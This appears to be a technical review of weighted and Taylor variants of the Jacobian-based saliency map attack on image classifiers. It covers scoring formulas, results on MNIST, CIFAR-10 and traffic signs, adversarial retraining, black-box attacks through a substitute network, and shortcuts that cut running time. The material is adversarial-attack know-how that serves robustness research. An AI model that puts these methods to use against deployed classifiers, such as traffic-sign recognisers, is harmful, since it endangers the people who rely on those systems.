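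The distance $1-x_i$ appears in both factors, so the TJSMA score for a single component is the WJSMA score times $(1-x_i)^2$. For example, two pixels with equal gradients, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta^W = -1$, both have a WJSMA score of 2, but the TJSMA score is 0.02 for a pixel at 0.9 and 1.62 for one at 0.1.

| Value of the pixel | Distance to 1 | $\alpha^T$ | $\beta^T$ | WJSMA score | TJSMA score |
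|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.9 | 2 | 1.62 |

The TJSMA scores differ by a factor of 81, while the expected effects on the logits differ by a factor of 9.

Combey and colleagues state their aim as maximising the distance times the slope of $\log F_t$, but the printed score squares the distance. The square fits the rest of the definition because WJSMA's score is already a product of two gradients. Doubling both gradients quadruples the score, so doubling the distance should do the same. Suppose one pixel has $u = v = 3$ and can move by 0.5, and another has $u = v = 2$ and can move by 1. When $F_t$ is close to 0, the expected rises in $\log F_t$ are 3 and 4, so the second pixel is better. TJSMA scores them 2.25 and 4 and picks the second. Multiplying the WJSMA scores by the distance only once would give 4.5 and 4, and the attack would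 pick the first.

The distance never changes which single components qualify, because it multiplies both factors by the same positive number, but it can change which pairs qualify. For example, a component at 0 with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta^W = +1$ and a partner with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta^W = -4$ qualify together under WJSMA, with a score of 12. If the partner is already at 0.9, TJSMA calculates $\alpha^T = 3.1$ and $\beta^T = +0.6$ for the pair and rejects it, because the partner has too little room left to offset the first component's effect on the competing classes.

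TJSMA and WJSMA make identical choices if every component is either 0 or 1. A component at 0 has a distance of 1, so multiplying by it leaves the gradients unchanged, and both attacks exclude components that are already at 1. Most pixels in an MNIST digit belong to the black background or the nearly white strokes. The two attacks can therefore differ substantially only through the grey pixels, mostly at the edges of strokes, where a steep gradient may lead WJSMA to change a pixel that is already bright. Colour photographs contain many more intermediate values, so the distance affects more of the candidates.

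Combey and colleagues illustrate this with an MNIST image of a 1 that all three attacks turn into a 5. WJSMA and TJSMA raise the target class's probability much sooner than JSMA does. TJSMA at first behaves like WJSMA, then selects a more effective component and reaches the target faster. This single example doesn't show how often the attacks diverge in this way.

The distance factor suits an attack that saturates its pixels. If each step changes a pixel by only 0.1, pixels at 0 and 0.5 move by the same amount, but the factor still makes the first pixel's score four times as high. Combey and colleagues used full steps in their main targeted tests, so this mismatch did not arise there.

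The factor also favours a low L0 distance over a low L2 distance. When the attack saturates the two pixels in the table, the one at 0.1 moves nine times as far as the other and adds 81 times as much to the squared L2 distance. TJSMA may still achieve a lower total L2 distance if it needs sufficiently fewer changes.

When the attack darkens pixels, the sign conditions reverse, so a component qualifies when $\alpha$ is negative and $\beta^W$ is positive. The room to change becomes the distance to the lower limit, $x_i$, so the pixel at 0.9 scores 81 times as high as the pixel at 0.1. A black pixel scores 0, so the attack avoids the steps M-JSMA wastes on pairs of black pixels. In an image of a digit, the attack therefore chooses mainly among pixels in the strokes. WJSMA uses the same weights in both directions, and only the signs in its conditions change.

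### What "probabilistic" means

"Probabilistic" in the title of the 2020 paper refers to the classifier's output probabilities, which serve as weights. Neither WJSMA nor TJSMA makes random choices, so given the same network, image and target, and a fixed rule for ties, each attack always changes the same pixels in the same order.

The same research group also developed attacks that use randomness. The journal version of the paper by Combey and colleagues appeared on 13 November 2020. Later that month, *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks* (Césaire, Schott and colleagues, 2020) presented a method that draws the size of each change at random. Hatem Hajri is an author of both papers. Césaire and colleagues class JSMA, WJSMA and TJSMA as deterministic because these attacks apply the largest possible change to whichever components they select.

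Their basic targeted attack, which brightens one component at a time, repeats four steps.

1. Find the component with the highest value of $(1-x_i)\,\partial F_t/\partial x_i$.
2. Draw several random step sizes, usually ten, from a folded Gaussian distribution. This is a normal distribution centred on 0 with the minus signs removed, and its spread is set to $1-x_i$.
3. Apply each step size to a separate copy of the image, and cut off any value above 1.
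4. Run the classifier on all the copies, keep the one with the highest target probability, and remove the component from the search.

The second step is random, so two runs on the same image can produce different results. For a component at 0.4, the spread is 0.6 and the average draw is about 0.48, so the attack tries various partial changes as well as some that reach the limit.

The first step ranks input features by the slope of the target's probability multiplied by the distance left to move. This ranking follows from the same kind of first-order estimate as TJSMA. The average size of a folded Gaussian step is proportional to its spread, so the expected gain in $F_t$ is roughly proportional to $(1-x_i)$ times the slope. The score no longer has separate factors for the target and its competitors, and a slope shared by all the logits has no effect on it. Césaire and colleagues used the simpler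 ranking that the log-softmax calculation supports, but they also changed the step sizes, so their results cannot show how much the ranking alone contributes.

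## Targeted tests of the weighted and Taylor attacks

Combey and colleagues compared WJSMA and TJSMA with JSMA on two classifiers, one for MNIST digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs. Both new attacks reached the target class more often than JSMA and changed fewer components when they succeeded. The published averages understate this advantage because they leave out failed attempts, which were much more common with JSMA. The gain in success rate also depends on the classifier. It was about 10 percentage points on the first MNIST network but only about 3 on a second.

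### Networks, images and budget

The MNIST classifier resembles LeNet-5. It has two convolutional layers with 20 and 50 filters, followed by a hidden layer of 500 units, and it classified 99.49% of the test images correctly. The CIFAR-10 classifier has seven convolutional layers and classified 99.96% of its training images correctly, but only 83.81% of the test images.

Combey and colleagues attacked only images that the classifier got right, and targeted all nine wrong classes for each. They used the whole training set and 9,949 test images from MNIST, and 9,995 training images and 8,381 test images from CIFAR-10. The total is 88,325 images and 794,925 attempts per attack. They write "more than 790,000 images" in their conclusion, which matches the number of attempts rather than the number of images.

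All three attacks searched over pairs of components, fully brightened the chosen ones and could take at most 56 steps. The evaluation script in *probabilistic jsma* counts an attempt as successful if it changed fewer than 114 components. This matches the 56-step limit, which allows at most 112 changes because each step changes two components.

The code for all three attacks derives from CleverHans, so differences in the search loop are unlikely to explain the results. But the baseline most likely uses logits, so the tests do not show whether the new attacks beat JSMA with probabilities. The tests also cover only small images, because the new attacks, like JSMA, require too much computation to run on large ones.

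### Success rates and changed components

The table gives the results on test images. The mean L0 distance counts components and covers successful attempts only.

| | JSMA | WJSMA | TJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, success rate | 87.34% | 96.98% | 98.68% |
| MNIST, mean L0 | 44.63 | 38.10 | 35.50 |
| CIFAR-10, success rate | 84.91% | 94.99% | 96.96% |
| CIFAR-10, mean L0 | 46.13 | 38.82 | 37.45 |

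On MNIST, WJSMA failed about a quarter as often as JSMA, and TJSMA about a tenth as often. On CIFAR-10, WJSMA failed about a third as often as JSMA, and TJSMA about a fifth as often. Successful TJSMA attacks on digits took about 18 steps on average, compared with 22 for JSMA.

The results on training images were almost the same as on test images. Success rates differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and mean L0 distances by at most 0.9 components. The CIFAR-10 classifier had nearly memorised its training images, but this did not make them noticeably harder to attack.

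These figures are identical in an early version of the paper and in the journal version of November 2020. The MNIST network's training accuracy changed from 100% to 99.98%, but the results table still lists all 60,000 training images as correctly classified, when about 12 should be misclassified. The text gives WJSMA's gain in success rate on the MNIST test images as 9.46 points, while the table gives 9.64. Neither discrepancy affects the comparison.

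The CIFAR-10 averages count colour channels, so TJSMA's 37.45 changed components could be spread over about 12 to 37 pixels, and JSMA's over about 15 to 46. TJSMA could therefore have changed more pixels than JSMA, even though it changed fewer components.

### Counting the failures

The average over successful attempts can change greatly with the budget alone, as a test in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) shows. JSMA attacked ten images, with every wrong class as a target. It succeeded in 33% of attempts when it could change 1% of the features and in 89% when it could change 5%. The average share of features changed in successful attempts rose from 0.19% to 1.28%, because the larger budget allowed the attack to complete harder attempts. With the smaller budget, the average over all attempts was 0.8%, about four times the average over successes.

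The same effect biases the comparison of TJSMA's average with JSMA's against TJSMA. In at least 11% of the MNIST attempts, TJSMA succeeded and JSMA failed, and these attempts were probably among the harder ones. If TJSMA succeeded wherever JSMA did, and its extra successes took 80 components each, its average on the attempts that both attacks completed would be about 30 components instead of 35.5, and the gap to JSMA would be about 15 instead of 9.

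A simple correction is to count every failure at the cap of 112 components. If $s$ is the success rate and $L$ the published mean, the average over all attempts is

$$sL + (1-s)\cdot 112.$$

Applied to the published test results, this gives the following averages.

| | JSMA | WJSMA | TJSMA | JSMA minus TJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, successes only | 44.63 | 38.10 | 35.50 | 9.13 |
| MNIST, all attempts | 53.16 | 40.33 | 36.51 | 16.65 |
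| CIFAR-10, successes only | 46.13 | 38.82 | 37.45 | 8.68 |
| CIFAR-10, all attempts | 56.07 | 42.49 | 39.72 | 16.35 |

Under a fixed budget, TJSMA's advantage is nearly twice as large as in the published averages. Even this correction favors JSMA, because an attempt that failed after 112 changes would have needed at least 114 to succeed, if it could succeed at all, and JSMA had by far the most such attempts.

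Removing the cap, as Carlini and Wagner did, would include almost every attempt in the average, but some of the images would be too heavily altered for people to read reliably.

The corrected averages also separate the effects of the two changes to the score. On MNIST, weighting by class probability saves 12.83 components per attempt, and including how far each component can still move saves another 3.82. On CIFAR-10, the savings are 13.58 and 2.77. The probability weights therefore account for roughly 80% of the total saving on each dataset.

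Surprisingly, the distance factor helps more on MNIST, where few pixels have the intermediate values that make it matter. This may be because WJSMA often picks the grey pixels at the edges of strokes, where a small change in shape can turn one digit into another. Checking this would require the values of the chosen pixels, which the published results do not include.

### Results on individual attempts

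Averages can hide cases in which JSMA does better than the newer attacks, so Combey and colleagues counted how often each attack needed strictly fewer steps than both of the others. TJSMA did so most often on both datasets, by a clear margin, and WJSMA did so much more often than JSMA. The count excludes attempts in which WJSMA and TJSMA tied ahead of JSMA, so it understates how often at least one of them beat JSMA.

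WJSMA needed fewer steps than TJSMA on a large share of the images, so TJSMA was not uniformly better. JSMA also outperformed both on some attempts, which is possible because all three attacks are greedy.

JSMA won by smaller margins than it lost. On MNIST, the new attacks changed fewer than 10 extra components on average when they did worse than JSMA, while JSMA changed more than 17 extra when it did worse than them. With these margins, JSMA would have to win at least 63% of the attempts that were not ties to match the new attacks on average, but it won less often than either of them. The margins on CIFAR-10 were similar.

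### A network that JSMA fools more easily

Combey and colleagues also ran all three attacks on their second, slightly less accurate MNIST network, using the first 1,000 test images.

| | Main network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 99.98% | 99.34% |
| Test accuracy | 99.49% | 98.94% |
| JSMA success | 87.34% | 96.7% |
| WJSMA success | 96.98% | over 99.5% |
| TJSMA success | 98.68% | over 99.5% |

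On the second network, JSMA already succeeded on 96.7% of attempts, so no attack could have improved on it by more than 3.3 percentage points. JSMA still failed more than six times as often as the new attacks, which failed on less than 0.5% of attempts.

Combey and colleagues presented the first network in detail partly because it was "giving us more advantage with respect to JSMA". The headline gain of about ten points therefore comes from the more favourable of two networks. They did not publish L0 distances for the second network, so it is unknown whether the new attacks also changed six to nine fewer components on it.

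The results have no error bars, but the choice of images probably adds little uncertainty. Even if all nine attempts on an image always had the same outcome, the standard error of JSMA's success rate on the MNIST test set would be about 0.3 percentage points, much smaller than the difference between the two networks. Estimating the typical gain would require training several networks in the same way and repeating the attacks on each.

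The CIFAR-10 results come from only one network, and nothing indicates whether it is a favourable case. TJSMA's lead over WJSMA, 1.7 points on MNIST and 2.0 on CIFAR-10, is also harder to generalise than the lead of both over JSMA. It is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test images, but another network could easily change it.

### Training on the attacks' own examples

Combey and colleagues also used the attacks to try to make the MNIST classifier harder to fool. They added 20,000 altered images, 2,000 per class, to the 60,000 ordinary training images and trained a new network on the combined set. They did this once for each of the three attacks, then ran all three attacks on each new network. The code in *probabilistic jsma* adds only examples that reached their target within the budget.

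The table gives the success rate and then the mean L0 distance of successful attempts. The first row repeats the results for the original network.

| Examples added | JSMA attack | WJSMA attack | TJSMA attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.34% / 44.63 | 96.98% / 38.10 | 98.68% / 35.50 |
| JSMA | 77.94% / 54.48 | 84.79% / 52.66 | 85.08% / 52.83 |
| WJSMA | 77.61% / 56.29 | 90.05% / 52.72 | 92.01% / 52.18 |
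| TJSMA | 76.42% / 54.26 | 86.18% / 54.20 | 87.36% / 54.49 |

Every attack did worse on every retrained network. Combey and colleagues report that success fell by about 8 percentage points and the number of steps rose by about 26%. But in their table, the nine success rates fell by an average of 10.2 points and the nine L0 distances rose by an average of 38%.

They conclude that networks trained on WJSMA and TJSMA examples perform best, but the table does not support this for WJSMA. The network trained on JSMA examples resisted the JSMA attack about as well as the one trained on WJSMA examples, and resisted the two stronger attacks better, by 5.3 and 6.9 points. In the next sentence, they acknowledge that the JSMA-trained network has the lowest success rates, which is true for two of the three attacks.

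An early version of the paper also stated that defending against JSMA has less effect on WJSMA and TJSMA than the reverse. The final table shows the opposite. Adding JSMA examples reduced WJSMA's success by 12.2 points and TJSMA's by 13.6, the two largest falls, while adding examples from the new attacks reduced JSMA's success by 9.7 and 10.9 points.

Counting failures at 112 components combines both measures into one number, with higher values meaning a more resistant network.

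| Examples added | JSMA attack | WJSMA attack | TJSMA attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 40.3 | 36.5 |
| JSMA | 67.2 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| WJSMA | 68.8 | 58.6 | 57.0 |
| TJSMA | 67.9 | 62.2 | 61.8 |

By this measure, the networks trained on JSMA and TJSMA examples are practically equal. TJSMA's network is ahead by less than one component against each attack. The network trained on WJSMA examples is slightly better against JSMA but clearly worse against the other two attacks, so a defender who expects the strongest available attack would have no reason to choose it.

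WJSMA was most successful on the network trained on WJSMA examples, although a network might be expected to best resist the attack whose examples it has seen. The number of altered pixels in the training examples doesn't explain the order either. TJSMA's successful examples had the fewest altered pixels, yet they worked almost as well for training as JSMA's, which had the most.

Ordinary variation between networks could account for much of this pattern, since each row of the table comes from a single training run. The two networks trained without altered images differed by more than nine points in their resistance to JSMA, more than any two of the three retrained networks did. The experiment also lacks a control network retrained without the extra examples. The higher L0 distances are stronger evidence that the training helped, because the averages for WJSMA and TJSMA rose by at least 38%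 on all three networks.

Retraining gave only limited protection. TJSMA still reached its target in at least 85% of attempts on every retrained network, within the same 56-step limit. The extra examples came from attacks on the original network, and a new attack can target different weaknesses in the retrained one.

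## Weighted and Taylor attacks without a target class

Combey and colleagues also added their weights to NT-JSMA and M-JSMA, the two attacks that accept any wrong class, to create NT-WJSMA, NT-TJSMA and M-WJSMA. On a traffic sign classifier, each new attack succeeded more often than its unweighted counterpart and changed fewer input components. When the attacker had no access to the classifier's internals, the weights helped some versions and harmed others.

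### The two factors

Like NT-JSMA, NT-WJSMA tries to lower the true class $y$. It multiplies each wrong class's gradient by that class's current probability. For a pair $(p,q)$ that the attack would brighten, the factors are

$$\alpha_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial Z_y}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta^W_{pq} = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{k \neq y} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i},$$

and the score is $|\alpha_{pq}|\,\beta^W_{pq}$ if $\alpha_{pq} < 0$ and $\beta^W_{pq} > 0$, and 0 otherwise. NT-TJSMA has the same sign conditions but multiplies every gradient by $1-x_i$, the distance the component can still rise. Both attacks use NT-JSMA's loop.

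The log-softmax calculation behind WJSMA also supports this score. For the true class, it shows that the slope of $\log F_y$ for a pair is $(1-F_y)\,\alpha_{pq} - \beta^W_{pq}$. This slope is negative for every qualifying pair, so a small increase in the pair lowers the true class's probability.

### More weight for the runner-up

In a targeted attack on a confident classifier, the true class takes nearly all the weight in $\beta^W$. In NT-WJSMA, the true class has its own factor, and the weights apply only to the wrong classes. The most probable wrong class, which is the closest to overtaking the true one, gets the largest weight.

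Suppose a classifier has linear logits that start at 6 for the true class $y$, 3 for class $a$ and 0 for class $b$. The attack can brighten two pairs of black components, $P$ and $R$, and the two components of each pair have equal effects.

| Pair brightened | Change in $Z_y$ | Change in $Z_a$ | Change in $Z_b$ | NT-JSMA score | NT-WJSMA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | −1 | 0 | +4 | 4 | 0.009 |
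| $R$ | −1 | +3 | 0 | 3 | 0.142 |

NT-JSMA with logits picks $P$, which leaves the logits at 5, 3 and 4, so it then needs $R$ as well. NT-WJSMA picks $R$ and succeeds immediately, giving logits of 5, 6 and 0. The weights make no difference when two wrong classes are equally likely, so on the earlier example where NT-JSMA spread its gains over two such classes, NT-WJSMA would make the same first choice and also need four components.

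### Weighting the probabilities a second time

Combey and colleagues define each non-targeted attack in two versions, one for logits (-Z) and one for probabilities (-F). Both published versions brighten pixels; the hyphen is not a minus sign. The -F versions replace $Z$ with $F$ in the two factors but keep the weights $F_k$.

The log-softmax calculation produces weighted gradients of logits, so it doesn't justify weighting gradients of probabilities. Those gradients already contain the weight, because the derivative of $F_k$ has $F_k$ as a factor. Multiplying by $F_k$ again squares it. If the runner-up has a probability of 8% and another wrong class has 2%, the logit version weights their logit gradients 4 to 1, while the probability version weights them 16 to 1. In the example above, NT-JSMA with probabilities picks $R$ without extra weights.

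The paper does not explain the double weighting, but the sum $\sum_{k \neq y} F_k\,\partial F_k/\partial x_i$ is half the slope of $\sum_{k \neq y} F_k^2$, which is largest when one wrong class holds all the remaining probability. NT-WJSMA-F therefore gives higher scores to pairs that lower the true class's probability and concentrate the gain in a single wrong class. This could be useful, since only one wrong class has to overtake the true class, but it also excludes some helpful pairs. Suppose the probabilities are 0.90 for $y$, 0.08 for $a$ and 0.02 for $b$, and brightening a pair changes them at rates of −0.05, −0.02 and +0.07. The pair lowers the true class's probability, but its $\beta$ is −0.0002, so NT-WJSMA-F rejects it, while NT-JSMA-F would accept it.

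### M-WJSMA and the missing Taylor version

M-WJSMA searches the same way as M-JSMA, but uses the weighted targeted score for every wrong class and the weighted non-targeted score for the true class. It uses the same $\alpha$ and $\beta^W$ for brightening and darkening.

A Taylor version, M-TJSMA, would need separate factors for increases and decreases, because a component at 0.9 can rise by 0.1 but fall by 0.9. The next table shows a pair of components scored for a wrong class. Component $p$ is at 0.9, with $\alpha = -3$ and $\beta^W = +2$, and component $q$ is at 0.2, with $\alpha = +2$ and $\beta^W = -1$.

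| Score | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Move | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | −1 | +1 | Darken | 1 |
| Taylor, room to rise | +1.3 | −0.6 | Brighten | 0.78 |
| Taylor, room to fall | −2.3 | +1.6 | Darken | 3.68 |

With the Taylor factors, the same pair qualifies in both directions but has a different score in each. Combey and colleagues included M-TJSMA in their pseudocode but left it out of their experiments because they wanted to keep the paper and code simple and M-WJSMA already gave satisfactory results. They later call TJSMA "hardly compatible" with the maximal approach, which overstates the difficulty. The attack would need two tables of scores per class instead of one, or about 406 million scores per step instead of 203 million for a traffic sign image with 3,072 components and 43 classes.

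### A search set without black or white pixels

The published pseudocode for M-WJSMA excludes every component already at 0 or 1 from the search set, which avoids the steps M-JSMA wastes on black pixels. The one-way attack in CleverHans excludes only components already at the limit they would move towards.

The M-WJSMA rule would badly restrict an attack on a mostly black image. Suppose 630 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit are exactly 0 and 14 are exactly 1. The search set contains the other 140 pixels, which form 9,730 pairs, about 3% of the usual 306,936. Nearly all of these pixels lie in or beside the existing stroke, so the attack could not draw a new stroke in the background. On a thin digit with only 60 grey pixels, the attack would run out of pixels after 30 steps, well before the usual cap of 56. On a purely black and white image, the set would be empty and the attack would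 return the image unchanged.

M-TJSMA would not need this rule, because a pair of black pixels would score 0 for darkening but keep its full score for brightening.

### Traffic signs with full access

Combey and colleagues tested the attacks on GTSRB, a collection of colour photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes. Their classifier, a small network modelled on AlexNet, was 95.83% accurate on the test images. They attacked the first 1,000 test images with a budget of 3.7%, which again allows 56 steps and 112 changed components.

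The success rates do not correspond to whole numbers of images out of 1,000, but they all do out of 959. The classifier's accuracy implies that it classified about 958 images correctly, so the test probably counted only correctly classified images. The table includes the implied number of failures and an average over all attempts that counts each failure as 112 components.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean L0, successes | Implied failures | Mean L0, all attempts |
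|---|---|---|---|---|
| NT-JSMA | 91.35% | 20.66 | 83 | 28.6 |
| NT-WJSMA | 95.31% | 17.63 | 45 | 22.1 |
| NT-TJSMA | 96.87% | 15.86 | 30 | 18.9 |
| M-JSMA | 98.44% | 18.99 | 15 | 20.4 |
| M-WJSMA | 99.37% | 15.52 | 6 | 16.1 |

On average, NT-WJSMA changed fewer components than M-JSMA in successful attempts but more over all attempts, because it failed three times as often. M-WJSMA had the lowest averages on both measures and the highest success rate. It changed only 0.3 fewer components than NT-TJSMA in successful attempts, but 2.8 fewer over all attempts.

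For the non-targeted attack, the probability weights save 6.5 components per attempt and the distance factor saves another 3.2. That is about a third of the total saving, compared with roughly a fifth in the targeted tests. The fall from 83 failures to 45 is too large to be explained by the choice of images, but the differences between 45 and 30 and between 15 and 6 are less certain. All five rows come from a single classifier.

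Combey and colleagues describe these L0 figures as pixels, but each colour channel counts separately, so NT-TJSMA's average of 15.86 could correspond to about 5 to 16 pixels.

They do not label the results as using logits or probabilities, and the evidence conflicts. They write that the later success rates on a substitute network agree with these results, at least for the -F versions, which suggests probabilities. But an example in *probabilistic jsma* that leaves the output setting at its default saves its results in a folder marked "z", which suggests logits. If the attacks used logits, the weights may only have restored information that NT-JSMA-F already uses. If they used probabilities, the gain came from the double weighting that has no derivation.

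A 2025 test by Gao and colleagues also found that weighting helps when any wrong class counts as a success. The attacks on ResNet-18 classifiers could change up to eight pixels per image. WJSMA succeeded on 51.56% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 43.79% for non-targeted JSMA. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the rates were 49.78% and 43.87%. WJSMA's changes were smaller in L2 distance on both datasets. It is unclear whether the JSMA baseline used probabilities or logits. Gao and colleagues write its score with probabilities, but the 2015 paper did the same and computed the score from logits. They did not test the Taylor or maximal versions.

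### Attacking through a substitute

All these attacks need the classifier's gradients. An attacker who can only submit images and read the predicted labels can train a substitute classifier, attack that, and try the altered images on the original classifier. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to do this with few queries.

1. Collect a small set of representative images, such as ten of each digit.
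2. Ask the target for the label of each image, and train the substitute on those labels.
3. Make a slightly altered copy of each image. The sign of the substitute's derivative for the assigned label determines the direction in which each component moves.
4. Add the copies to the set, which doubles its size, and repeat from step 2.

The attacker uses the copies to learn how the target's outputs vary around the known images. The goal is to reproduce the target's decision boundaries, not to make the substitute as accurate as possible. In the 2016 test, a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the images the researchers had prepared using their substitute.

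Combey and colleagues applied this method to their traffic sign classifier. Their substitute had three small convolutional layers and one output layer. By default, their code adds copies in six rounds and moves each component by 0.1. They then attacked 1,000 further test images.

The attacks also ran without the usual stopping rule, since images that only just fool the substitute often fail on the target. Each attack continued until it had changed a fixed share of the components. By the usual step formula, shares of 1%, 3% and 5% correspond to 30, 92 and 152 components, so the largest exceeds the 112 allowed in the white-box test.

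Each cell in the next table gives the success rate on the substitute, followed by the transfer rate, which is the share of images that fooled the target.

| Attack | 1% changed | 3% changed | 5% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NT-JSMA-Z | 65.9% / 43.0% | 88.5% / 65.1% | 96.0% / 71.9% |
| NT-WJSMA-Z | 75.4% / 46.5% | 95.5% / 67.2% | 98.7% / 73.6% |
| NT-TJSMA-Z | 78.6% / 48.2% | 97.7% / 70.2% | 99.9% / 77.9% |
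| M-JSMA-Z | 37.0% / 31.8% | 68.9% / 58.8% | 83.5% / 72.7% |
| M-WJSMA-Z | 40.7% / 34.2% | 67.4% / 59.2% | 79.5% / 68.4% |
| NT-JSMA-F | 75.3% / 48.1% | 94.4% / 69.3% | 98.5% / 76.3% |
| NT-WJSMA-F | 77.1% / 44.8% | 95.8% / 64.1% | 99.0% / 71.1% |
| NT-TJSMA-F | 80.1% / 50.3% | 98.6% / 70.7% | 100% / 77.2% |
| M-JSMA-F | 77.0% / 45.4% | 99.0% / 64.5% | 100% / 72.3% |
| M-WJSMA-F | 77.4% / 43.4% | 99.2% / 65.3% | 100% / 72.1% |

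### Where the ranking changes

The probability version of NT-TJSMA has the highest transfer rate at budgets up to 3%, and the logit version has the highest at 4% and 5%. The table omits the 2% and 4% budgets. Combey and colleagues recommend NT-TJSMA-F overall, but its lead over unweighted NT-JSMA-F is only 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a single transfer rate is about 1.5 points. The consistent lead across budgets adds little certainty, because a run with a larger budget starts with the same changes as a run with a smaller one.

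NT-WJSMA-F fooled the substitute more often than NT-JSMA-F at every budget, but it transferred worse each time, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. The double weighting may explain this, because it concentrates the attack on the substitute's runner-up class, and the target may have a different runner-up for the same image. An attack that only lowers the true class's score depends less on the two networks ranking the other classes similarly. With logits, where the weighting is milder, NT-WJSMA transferred better than NT-JSMA at every budget.

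NT-TJSMA-F uses the same double weighting and still transfers well, so the distance factor must make up for the loss. Adding this factor to NT-WJSMA raised the transfer rate in all ten comparisons, by 1.7 to 7.3 points. Every attack changes the same number of components, so favoring those with more room to change probably alters the image more in total. Larger changes may transfer better whichever components the attack picks. Comparing the attacks at equal L2 distance would test this, but the paper gives no L2 figures for the transfer test.

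The maximal attacks led in the white-box test but do not lead here. When they use probabilities, they fool the substitute on at least 99% of images at the 3% budget but transfer less often than NT-JSMA-F. When they use logits, they do poorly even on the substitute.

M-JSMA with logits may spend steps on classes whose logits are too low to overtake the true class. The weights in M-WJSMA do not prevent this, because they apply only to the classes it pushes down and not to the wrong class it tries to raise. Suppose the logits are 8 for the true class, 5 for class $a$ and −5 for class $c$. One pair lowers the true class by 1 and raises $a$ by 2.5, while another lowers the true class by 1 and raises $c$ by 3. M-WJSMA-Z scores them 2.38 and 2.86, so it chooses the second pair, although $c$ has almost no chance of becoming the predicted class. NT-WJSMA-Z chooses the first pair and changes the prediction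 in one step.

An attack that fools the substitute less often can transfer just as well. At the 5% budget, M-JSMA-Z fooled the substitute on 83.5% of images and M-JSMA-F on all of them, yet their transfer rates were 72.7% and 72.3%.

These transfer rates may not carry over to larger images or to substitutes trained independently of the target. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) tested four other gradient-based few-pixel attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attacks changed about 10% to 13% of the pixels and fooled ResNet-50, the network that supplied the gradients, on at least 99.95% of images. Their average transfer rate was at most 20.27% on five other convolutional networks and 6.93% on five transformers, which have a different design. These attacks could change each colour value by at most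 10/255, while those of Combey and colleagues could use the full range and relied on a substitute trained on the target's answers.

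## Running time and where it comes from

An attack's running time is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. The slow parts of each step are computing the gradients and searching for the best pair. Weighting the score by class probabilities shortens attacks mainly by reducing the number of steps. The largest published speed gains, fivefold in 2020 and 81-fold in 2025, come mostly from making each step faster, and the time per step depends heavily on how the attack is programmed.

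### The number of pairs

An image with $n$ components has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The last column of the table gives the memory needed to store one score per pair at four bytes each.

| Image | Components | Pairs | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 306,936 | 1.2 MB |
| 32 by 32 colour photograph | 3,072 | 4,717,056 | 19 MB |
| 224 by 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | about 11.3 billion | 45 GB |

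The largest size in the table is the usual one for ImageNet. Existing programs need more memory than the table shows. CleverHans fills a square matrix in which every pair appears twice. This matrix would take about 91 GB for an ImageNet photograph, and CleverHans builds similar matrices for the two sums in the score. When Gao and colleagues tried non-targeted JSMA and WJSMA on ImageNet with a 24 GB graphics card, both ran out of memory. The Jacobian probably wasn't the cause, since it takes only about 0.6 GB for 1,000 classes.

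A program can avoid the memory problem by scoring the pairs in blocks and keeping only the best pair so far. It can also find the best pair without scoring them all. Replacing either component of a qualifying pair with one that has a higher $\alpha$ and a lower $\beta$ increases both factors of the pair's score. The program can therefore skip a component if two others each have a higher $\alpha$ and a lower $\beta$, since at least one of those two is not already in the pair and can replace it. For example, it can skip a component with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1$ if the image also has one with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -2$ and another with $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = -1.5$.

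To find the components worth keeping, the program sorts them by $\alpha$ and goes down the list, keeping a component only if its $\beta$ is lower than the second-lowest $\beta$ so far. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were unrelated, about 24 of the 150,528 components would remain on average, forming fewer than 300 pairs. More would remain in a network where components that strongly raise the target also tend to raise its competitors. The shortcut follows from the definition of the score and applies equally to WJSMA and TJSMA, so these attacks don't require the quadratic search.

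### Two gradients instead of one per class

Neural network software computes derivatives with a backward pass, which starts from a single output number and returns its derivative with respect to every input component. The full Jacobian takes one pass per class. The targeted score doesn't need the full Jacobian, because the competing classes enter it only as a sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives:

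$$\beta_i = \sum_{k \neq t} \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_{k \neq t} Z_k.$$

One backward pass from $Z_t$ gives $\alpha$ for all components, and another from the sum of the other logits gives $\beta$. For WJSMA, the second pass starts from a weighted sum:

$$\beta^W_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_{k \neq t} w_k Z_k, \qquad w_k = F_k(x) \text{ held fixed.}$$

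The program has to treat the weights as constants, because otherwise the derivative would include extra terms for the change in the weights, and those terms are not part of the score. TJSMA uses the same two passes and then multiplies the results by $1 - x_i$.

The next table gives the minimum work per step for each kind of attack. With unweighted probabilities, $\beta = -\alpha$, so one pass is enough and sorting replaces the pair search. The maximal attacks compare scores across all classes, so they need a separate gradient for each one.

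| Attack | Backward passes | Pair searches |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA or NT-JSMA, logits | 2 | 1 |
| WJSMA, TJSMA and their non-targeted versions | 2 | 1 |
| JSMA or NT-JSMA, probabilities | 1 | None |
| M-JSMA or M-WJSMA, logits | One per class | One per class |
| M-JSMA, probabilities | One per class | None |

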